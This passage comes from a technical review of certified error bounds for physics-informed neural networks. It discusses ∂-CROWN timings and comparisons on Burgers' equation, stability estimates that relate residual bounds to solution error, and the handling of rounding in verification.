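All the times come from a laptop with a 10-core M1 Max processor. Eiras and colleagues trained three of the networks themselves, which took 13, 24 and 19 minutes. Certifying the residuals of those networks took 350 to 850 times as long. Evaluating the residual of a Burgers network at a million random points took 0.21 seconds.

Two results for Burgers' equation roughly show how the bound improves with time. After 130,000 splits and $10^4$ seconds, the certified bound on the squared residual was 13.0, or 3.6 unsquared. After 2 million splits it was 0.103, or 0.32 unsquared. The number of splits grew by a factor of 15, while the unsquared bound's excess over the sampled maximum fell by a factor of 19, from 3.47 to 0.187. This is close to the theoretical rate, since with two inputs, halving the width of every box takes four times as many boxes and cuts the error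 of the straight-line bounds to about a quarter. If the trend continued, bringing the Burgers bound to within 10% of the sampled maximum would take about 45 days.

The 2 million splits required 8 million runs of ∂-CROWN and left 6 million boxes in the list. One run took about 0.035 seconds for Burgers and 0.15 seconds for Schrödinger. The Schrödinger network is five times as wide, and its runs should have taken at least ten times as long according to the theoretical operation counts. Fixed overheads probably account for most of the running time in networks this small, so these times are a poor guide to how long runs on much larger networks would take.

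Better hardware should help considerably, because the boxes do not depend on one another. A program could split the thousand worst at once, and the result would still be valid. Ellinas and colleagues ran αβ-CROWN on a graphics card in batches of 2,048.

### Comparisons on Burgers' equation

Eiras and colleagues also call the method efficient. To test this, they compared it on the Burgers network with alternatives including LiRPA, which is the generalised CROWN with full back-propagation, and interval propagation, which uses interval arithmetic throughout. They allowed each about $10^4$ seconds, or just under three hours.

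| Method | Certified squared residual | Certified residual |
|---|---|---|
| ∂-CROWN with greedy splitting | 13.0 | 3.6 |
| ∂-CROWN with uniform splitting | 151 | 12.3 |
| LiRPA | 178 | 13.3 |
| ∂-CROWN with simpler lines for σ′ and σ″ | 434 | 20.8 |
| Interval propagation | 2,780 | 52.7 |

On this network, ∂-CROWN gives clearly tighter bounds than the two rival methods, and both the greedy splitting and the careful choice of lines contribute a lot to this. But the comparison covers only one equation and only the early part of a run. After $10^4$ seconds, the best squared bound was still about 700 times the sampled maximum.

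The boxes have to be very small for the bounds to be tight. Uniform splitting made 160,000 splits, which left about 480,000 boxes, each covering on average two millionths of the domain. The bound on the worst box was still 92 times the sampled maximum. The greedy version used fewer splits and concentrated them where the bounds were loose. For both Burgers and Schrödinger, large areas away from the solution's peaks and troughs needed comparatively few splits.

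### Training for a smaller worst case

Training a better network can also give a better certificate. Eiras and colleagues tried physics-informed adversarial training on Burgers' equation, in which each training step first moves the collocation points a short distance towards places where the residual is larger, then reduces the residual there. They switched to this method after 6,000 steps of ordinary training.

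The sampled squared residual fell from 0.018 to 0.0036 and the certified one from 0.103 to 0.0239. The certified error in the initial condition rose from $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ to $8.2 \times 10^{-6}$, but stayed tiny. The method did not train stably on the Schrödinger equation, so the evidence for its benefit comes from a single example.

The new residual certificate reportedly took 125,000 splits and $2.8 \times 10^5$ seconds, which is inconsistent with the timings for the ordinary Burgers network. There, 130,000 splits took only $10^4$ seconds, and 2 million took $2.8 \times 10^5$ seconds. The new network is no slower to bound, since 5,000 splits on its initial condition took 91 seconds, compared with 117 for the ordinary network. The 2023 version of the paper gives the same two figures without explaining them. It also plots the progress of both networks over their first 125,000 splits,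 so that number may have been copied from the plot into the table by mistake.

The estimated benefit of adversarial training depends on how many splits the certificate took. If it took 2 million, the training improved the bound by a factor of 4.3, slightly less than it improved the sampled maximum. If it took 125,000, the bound should be compared with the 13.0 that the ordinary network had reached after about as many splits, and the new network would be hundreds of times easier to certify. The plot shows the bound converging faster for the adversarially trained network, but the matching running times make 2 million more likely.

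### Objections from a rival method

Ellinas and colleagues criticise the 2023 version of ∂-CROWN on two points. One is that it requires differentiable activation functions. They instead replace each derivative with a finite difference,

$$\partial_x u_\theta \approx \frac{u_\theta(x+h) - u_\theta(x)}{h},$$

so that a verifier only has to bound outputs of the network, whatever its activation function. But this has two costs. The resulting bound applies to the difference quotient, and it covers the true residual only if someone also bounds the error of the approximation, which Ellinas and colleagues measured at sample points. The division also magnifies any looseness. With their step of $h = 10^{-6}$, a gap of 0.001 in the bounds on the output can become a gap of 1,000 or more in the bound on the derivative.

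In their tests, the method reached a bound of 2.8 million for Burgers and 3,600 for Schrödinger within five hours, while αβ-CROWN with input splitting reached 44.7 and 4.6. These bounds can't be compared directly with those for ∂-CROWN because the networks and hardware were different, but they suggest that finite differences are a poor substitute for exact derivative formulas here. The restriction to smooth activations also matters less than it seems for second-order equations. A network with the common ReLU activation is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero except at its kinks, where it is undefined. It therefore cannot represent the viscosity term in Burgers' equation.

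They also object that Algorithm 1 branches through the whole domain. Their own algorithm uses gradient steps to search for a large residual, then discards every box whose upper bound lies below the value found. This saves memory, which matters with 6 million boxes, but it would save few runs of ∂-CROWN, because Algorithm 1 keeps such boxes in its list without splitting them while a worse one remains. The gradient search is also not a reliable replacement for sampling. On their Burgers network, the largest residual it found from 100 starting points was 0.062, while sampling found 1.0.

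The finite-difference method did succeed on a smaller problem, an ordinary differential equation for an electrical generator. In 281 seconds it certified that the residual was at most 0.00309, which matched the largest value the gradient search had found. αβ-CROWN took 453 seconds and stopped at 0.092, because it only had to prove that the residual was below 0.1. Verifiers for classifiers usually work towards a fixed threshold like this, whereas Algorithm 1 keeps lowering its bound until the budget runs out. A user who knows the required tolerance can stop Algorithm 1 as soon as every box meets it.

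### Larger problems

Eiras and colleagues name running time as a limitation and attribute it to the loose bound on each box, which makes millions of splits necessary. They expect the number of boxes to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For a problem in three space dimensions and time, halving every width would split each box into 16 instead of four and still cut the error only to about a quarter. Deeper networks and higher-order equations also loosen the bound on each box.

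Eiras, Kumar and co-authors suggest tighter bounding lines and better splitting rules as possible remedies. Such a rule could, for example, divide the domain into unequal parts or be learned from data. They did not test the Navier–Stokes equations, the full equations of fluid flow from which Burgers' equation derives, because no suitable trained models were available.

Much simpler tools are enough for a very small problem. One of the tutorials in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, by Yidi Qi, certifies a network with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons and 97 weights in total, for $-u'' = \pi^2 \sin(\pi x)$ on $[0,1]$ with $u = 0$ at both ends. Qi's program cuts the interval into 10,000 equal parts, passes plain numerical ranges for $u$, $u'$ and $u''$ through the network, and rounds every bound outwards. The residual is at most 0.077 everywhere, or 0.0059 when squared, provided the software's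 tanh and sine functions are accurate to the last digit. Qi kept the network shallow because the looseness of interval arithmetic compounds with depth. With two inputs, the same spacing would take 100 million boxes.

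## What a certified residual says about the error of the solution

The certificate for the Burgers network guarantees that the residual never exceeds 0.32, but it does not bound the solution error. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no formal guarantee related to $|u_\theta - u|$ within our framework". They point out that the true solution might not be unique and often has no formula, so only a numerical solver can approximate it.

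In the 2023 version of their paper, Eiras, Kumar and co-authors called a network that meets the three conditions of Definition 1 a correct solution to the PINN "and therefore the PDE". They omitted those words from the 2024 version, although in its introduction they still treat a network with a bounded residual as an approximation of the solution. The "therefore" is right if all three tolerances are zero and the problem has only one solution, because the network must then be that solution. Without uniqueness, zero tolerances are not enough. For $u' = 2\sqrt{u}$ with $u(0) = 0$, both $u = 0$ and $u = x^2$ satisfy every condition exactly, yet they differ by 1 at $x = 1$. When the tolerances are small but not zero, the solution error depends on how much the equation amplifies or damps small violations of the conditions.

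### Stability

The one-neuron network $u_\theta = \tanh x$ shows what is missing. The true solution of its equation, $u' = 1 - u$ with $u(0) = 0$, is $1 - \exp(-x)$. Its residual $f$ satisfies $u_\theta' = 1 - u_\theta + f$. Subtracting the equation for the true solution gives an equation for the solution error $e = u_\theta - u$:

$$e' = f - e, \qquad e(0) = 0.$$

The term $-e$ pulls the error back towards zero. The linear bounds on two halves of the interval showed that the residual is at most 0.261, so the error at $x = 0.5$ is at most $0.261 \times (1 - \exp(-0.5)) = 0.103$. The true error there is 0.069.

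A different equation, on the same interval and with the same certified bound on the residual, might have an error that obeys $e' = 10e + f$. The error then increases its own growth rate, and the limit at $x = 0.5$ becomes $0.261 \times (\exp(5) - 1)/10$, or about 3.8. The same residual certificate therefore allows an error 37 times as large as it did for the previous equation.

The missing ingredient is stability, which is a property of the equation and not of the network. A stability estimate has the form

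$$\text{solution error} \;\le\; C \times \text{residual} + \text{terms for the initial and boundary errors}.$$

The constant $C$ is 0.39 for the first equation and 14.7 for the second. It also depends on how one measures the error, and for Burgers' equation this makes an enormous difference. The error there satisfies

$$\partial_t e + u\,\partial_x e + (\partial_x u_\theta)\,e - \frac{0.01}{\pi}\,\partial_{x^2} e = f .$$

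The third term amplifies the error wherever the slope $\partial_x u_\theta$ is negative, and in the sharp layer the slope of the solution reaches about −150. A simple bound on the largest error has to allow for growth at that rate, which is a factor of $\exp(15)$, or about three million, after a tenth of a time unit.

The average error has a much better bound, because the flow can squeeze the error into a narrower and higher peak but cannot increase its total. If the boundary values are exact, the average of $|e|$ over the region grows at a rate no greater than the average of $|f|$. The certified bounds for the Burgers network then limit the average error at $t = 1$ to about 0.32, plus a small correction for its boundary errors of less than 0.001. This is a weak guarantee for a solution that lies between −1 and 1. Averaging the bounds of all the boxes instead of using the worst one would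 give a tighter limit, but greedy branching leaves many boxes with looser bounds than necessary.

### The evidence from the four networks

Eiras and colleagues linked the residual to the solution error empirically rather than through a formal guarantee. They took networks from different stages of training on Burgers' equation and computed a reference solution with a finite-difference solver. For each network, they recorded the largest residual and the largest solution error across a million random points, and found that the two were correlated.

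This correlation supports using the residual to compare networks for the same equation. But training tends to lower the residual and the error together, so a correlation across training stages is expected, and it doesn't put an upper limit on the error of a network with a given residual. The test also used sampled maxima for both quantities, so it didn't involve ∂-CROWN's bounds.

The 2024 version adds a comparison across all four equations. The table below combines it with the average errors the authors reported when they introduced the networks.

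| Equation | Squared residual, as listed | Largest solution error, as listed | Mean $\ell_2$ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.018 | 0.00378 | 0.00061 |
| Schrödinger | 0.000767 | 0.0000705 | 0.00174 |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.76 | 0.86 | 0.0079 |
| Diffusion-sorption | 21.09 | 0.99 | 0.099 |

The authors mislabel the residual column as ∂-CROWN bounds; its values are the sampled maxima from their main results. The certified values are higher but give the same ranking.

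The Schrödinger error is probably a squared value. It is almost the same as the largest squared error in that network's initial condition, which is 0.0000706, or 0.0084 before squaring. The range listed for the solution also fits a squared magnitude, since it goes up to 15.98 and the solution peaks at 4. If the Schrödinger error is squared, that network's largest error is more than twice that of the Burgers network, even though its residual is smaller.

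Residuals from the four equations don't share a common scale, because the size of a residual depends on the units. In the groundwater problem, for example, time runs from 0 to 500. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 would multiply the residual by 500, and its square by 250,000, without changing the predictions. Eiras and colleagues wrote in 2023 that residuals can't be compared across different PINNs, and they give a milder warning beside this table, but they still conclude that the table shows their framework can identify weaker models.

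The last two networks are certainly weak, with errors of 0.86 on a solution between −1 and 1 and 0.99 on a solution between 0 and 1. The Allen–Cahn network's mean error of 0.0079 does not reflect this weakness.

### From a residual bound to an error bound

In their 2022 paper *Certified Machine Learning*, Birgit Hillebrecht and Benjamin Unger had already derived an upper bound on a PINN's error for ordinary differential equations, which have a single input such as time. Their bound uses the residual and properties of the equation, and does not require the true solution. Eiras and colleagues cite this paper as a reason PINNs need error certification.

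Tanaka and Yatabe point out that bounds of this type require a limit on the residual over the whole domain, along with other global quantities, but standard implementations often estimate these from a finite set of points. ∂-CROWN can provide the certified residual limit that the stability estimates need, but not the other quantities.

Haugen and colleagues carry out both steps for the heat and wave equations. For the heat equation $\partial_t u = \kappa\,\Delta u$, where $\Delta$ adds up the second derivatives in all space directions, they rely on an energy estimate. If the error is zero on the boundary, multiplying its equation by $e$ and integrating over the region gives

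$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dt}\int e^2 = -\kappa \int |\nabla e|^2 + \int f e .$$

The first term on the right is never positive, because diffusion smooths out the error, so only the residual can make the error grow. The resulting bound has an explicit constant and uses integrals of squares instead of maxima.

They compute the integral of the squared residual by dividing the domain into cells, evaluating the residual at the centre of each cell and adding a rigorous bound on how much it varies within the cell. They assume a rectangular domain and multiply the network's output by a factor such as $x(1-x)$ so that it is exactly zero on the boundary. Their algorithm checks a sequence of networks, such as those from successive stages of training, and accepts one only when its error bound falls below the user's tolerance.

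An integral is much less sensitive to narrow peaks than a maximum is. If the groundwater network's residual of 4.6 covered one hundred-thousandth of the domain, it would contribute only about 0.015 to the root-mean-square residual. For the same reason, a bound on the root-mean-square error does not rule out a large error in a small area.

### A broader set of equations

Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range of problems in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*. They are wrong to say they establish a direct theoretical link between residual-based training and solution error "for the first time". Hillebrecht and Unger had such a bound in 2022, and Haugen and colleagues had rigorous bounds for two PDEs in 2025. Mukherjee and colleagues themselves cite *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper that gives computable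 bounds for ordinary differential equations and first-order PDEs.

They add a general convergence theorem and more certified examples. The theorem addresses the problem that a function can be zero at every training point and 1 almost everywhere in between. If the problem has a unique solution and the networks stay within a compact set, the solution error goes to zero as the residual does. One way to ensure compactness is to fix the output at one point and limit how steep the networks can be. The theorem doesn't bound the error for a given residual, so the certified examples also need a stability constant for each equation.

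| Equation | Certified residual | Constant $C$ | Bound on solution error | Reference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.0321 | 0.125 | 0.00403 | 0.0018 |
| Heat, one dimension | 0.00316 | 1 | 0.00345 | 0.00266 |
| Wave, one dimension | 0.0000719 | 1.58 | 0.000465 | 0.000251 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.0228 | 1.72 | 0.0409 | 0.0219 |
| Linear elasticity | 0.00508 | 0.5 | 0.0155 | 0.0106 |

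The bounds include the initial and boundary errors, and different rows use different measures of error. For Allen–Cahn and elasticity, the residual and the initial or boundary error seem to be swapped in the published table, since the formulas reproduce the published bounds only with the values in the order shown here.

All five bounds are within a factor of 2.3 of the reference error. These are favourable cases, since four of the equations are linear and every constant is below 2. Certification was also easier than for the networks of Eiras and colleagues. 10,000 equal boxes were enough, and each residual took about 30 to 80 minutes on a graphics card. Most of the networks had only one hidden layer.

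The constant can vary widely within one family of equations, as it does for Allen–Cahn. Mukherjee and colleagues show that diffusion and the cubic term $\rho u^3$ can only reduce the root-mean-square error, which leaves growth at rate $\rho$ from the term $-\rho u$. The constant for a run of length $T$ is therefore $(\exp(\rho T) - 1)/\rho$. For $T = 1$, this is 1.72 at the $\rho = 1$ they tested and 29.5 at the $\rho = 5$ used by Eiras and colleagues.

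This estimate gives an error bound of about 103 for the certified residual of 3.29 and the initial error of 0.04 from the ∂-CROWN test, even if we ignore the network's small mismatch at the boundary. That bound is useless for a solution between −1 and 1. Guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of 0.1 would require a residual below about 0.0034 and a far smaller initial error.

For ordinary differential equations $u' = F(u)$, Mukherjee and colleagues use a general estimate:

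$$\text{solution error} \;\le\; \exp(LT) \times \text{initial error} + \frac{\exp(LT) - 1}{L} \times \text{residual}.$$

Here $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast $F$ can change with $u$. The formula does not account for the direction of the change, so it treats damping as growth. For the one-neuron example, $L = 1$ gives 0.169 instead of 0.103. With $L = 5$ and $T = 2$, the factor $\exp(10)$ is about 22,000, and the authors call such a bound practically useless. They avoid this by dividing the time interval into short pieces and using local constants on each.

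Even so, the bounds can be loose. For the Van der Pol equation, which describes an oscillator with nonlinear damping, the bound on the second variable was 0.017 at the mildest setting and 0.23 at the stiffest. The reference errors were 0.0003 and 0.0012.

### When an absolute bound is not enough

For some equations, no bound on the absolute residual, however small, would limit the error of the solution. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) studies two equations from control theory. One defines a Lyapunov function $V$, an energy-like quantity whose decrease along every path of a system proves that the system settles at its resting point. The equation sets this rate of decrease equal to a chosen cost $\omega(x)$, so $V(x)$ is the total cost along the path that starts at $x$.

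The error of an approximation $\hat V$ is then the integral of its residual along an infinitely long path. Liu gives an example in which the residual stays below an arbitrarily small limit but fades so slowly near the resting point that this integral is infinite. The remedy is to compare the residual with the cost. If $|r(x)| \le \eta\,\omega(x)$ everywhere, with $\eta < 1$, then integrating both sides along the path gives

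$$|\hat V(x) - V(x)| \le \eta\,V(x).$$

A similar result holds for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, whose solution is the lowest achievable cost of controlling a system. It also shows that the cost of a controller derived from the network exceeds this minimum by at most a fraction $2\eta/(1-\eta)$. For a pendulum, Liu certified $\eta = 3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the Lyapunov equation and $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for the control problem, each in about two minutes on one graphics card. The second value means that the controller's cost is within 0.05% of the minimum.

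At the resting point, both the residual and the cost are zero, so a verifier working with boxes can't easily decide which is larger nearby. Liu therefore bounds the second derivatives of the residual within a distance of 0.1 of that point and checks the inequality directly farther away. A ∂-CROWN certificate does not currently provide this comparison between the residual and the cost.

### Enclosing the solution directly

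Tanaka and Yatabe avoid the stability constant. For an ordinary differential equation $u' = F(t,u)$ with $u(0) = a$, they look for two functions that enclose the solution. The upper one, a super-solution, starts at or above $a$ and satisfies $\bar u' \ge F(t, \bar u)$. The lower one, a sub-solution, satisfies the opposite inequalities.

For example, the residual of the one-neuron network is never negative, so $\tanh x$ is a super-solution of $u' = 1 - u$. The residual is also at most 0.261, so $\tanh x - 0.261x$ is a sub-solution. The true solution at $x = 0.5$ must therefore lie between 0.332 and 0.462, and its actual value is 0.393.

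In Tanaka and Yatabe's method, one network approximates the solution and two more learn the distances to the upper and lower functions. The output layer keeps each distance positive and below a limit the user chooses. A verifier then checks the inequalities on small intervals of time and subdivides any interval where the check is inconclusive. If the equation amplifies errors, the upper and lower functions have to spread apart fast enough to satisfy the inequalities, so the check takes stability into account automatically. Tanaka and Yatabe demonstrate the method on three nonlinear equations, including one whose solution becomes infinite in finite time. Their theory covers a single first-order ordinary differential equation, not the PDEs that ∂-CROWN handles.

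### Rounding

The proofs behind ∂-CROWN assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. Eiras and colleagues do not discuss rounding when they present their certificates. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so rounding probably changes a bound such as 0.32 by far too little to notice.

Rounding matters more when the margins are small. At a distance of 0.1 from the pendulum's resting point, Liu's Lyapunov condition requires a residual below $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$. Rounding a number near 1 to single precision can cause an error of $6 \times 10^{-8}$, and evaluating a network accumulates many such errors.

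Interval arithmetic keeps bounds valid despite rounding error by rounding the lower end of a range down and the upper end up after every operation. Tanaka and Yatabe explain that IEEE 754, the standard for computer arithmetic, includes the modes that make this possible, which always round up or always round down. With three digits, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval $[0.333, 0.334]$, and multiplying by 3 gives $[0.999, 1.01]$, which contains the correct answer, 1. Ordinary rounding would give 0.999, which is too low to be an upper bound.

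∂-CROWN could use the same technique and keep its straight lines. A line can have any slope the computer can store, as long as the program shifts the line far enough to stay on the correct side of the curve. The program must also allow for rounding when it combines the lines.

A residual certificate can only apply to the network as an exact mathematical formula. The program that a user runs rounds its calculations, so its output changes in tiny steps and has no meaningful derivative. Rounding also makes the program's output differ slightly from the formula's, and this difference contributes separately to the solution error.

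*TorchLean* addresses this difference by defining 32-bit arithmetic inside the proof language Lean, according to IEEE 754, and including models that relate rounded results to exact ones. Lean can then check statements about both the rounded computation and the ideal formula, using one shared definition of the network. These proofs apply to a particular machine only if it follows the same rules, and a graphics card that adds terms in a different order can round to a different result.
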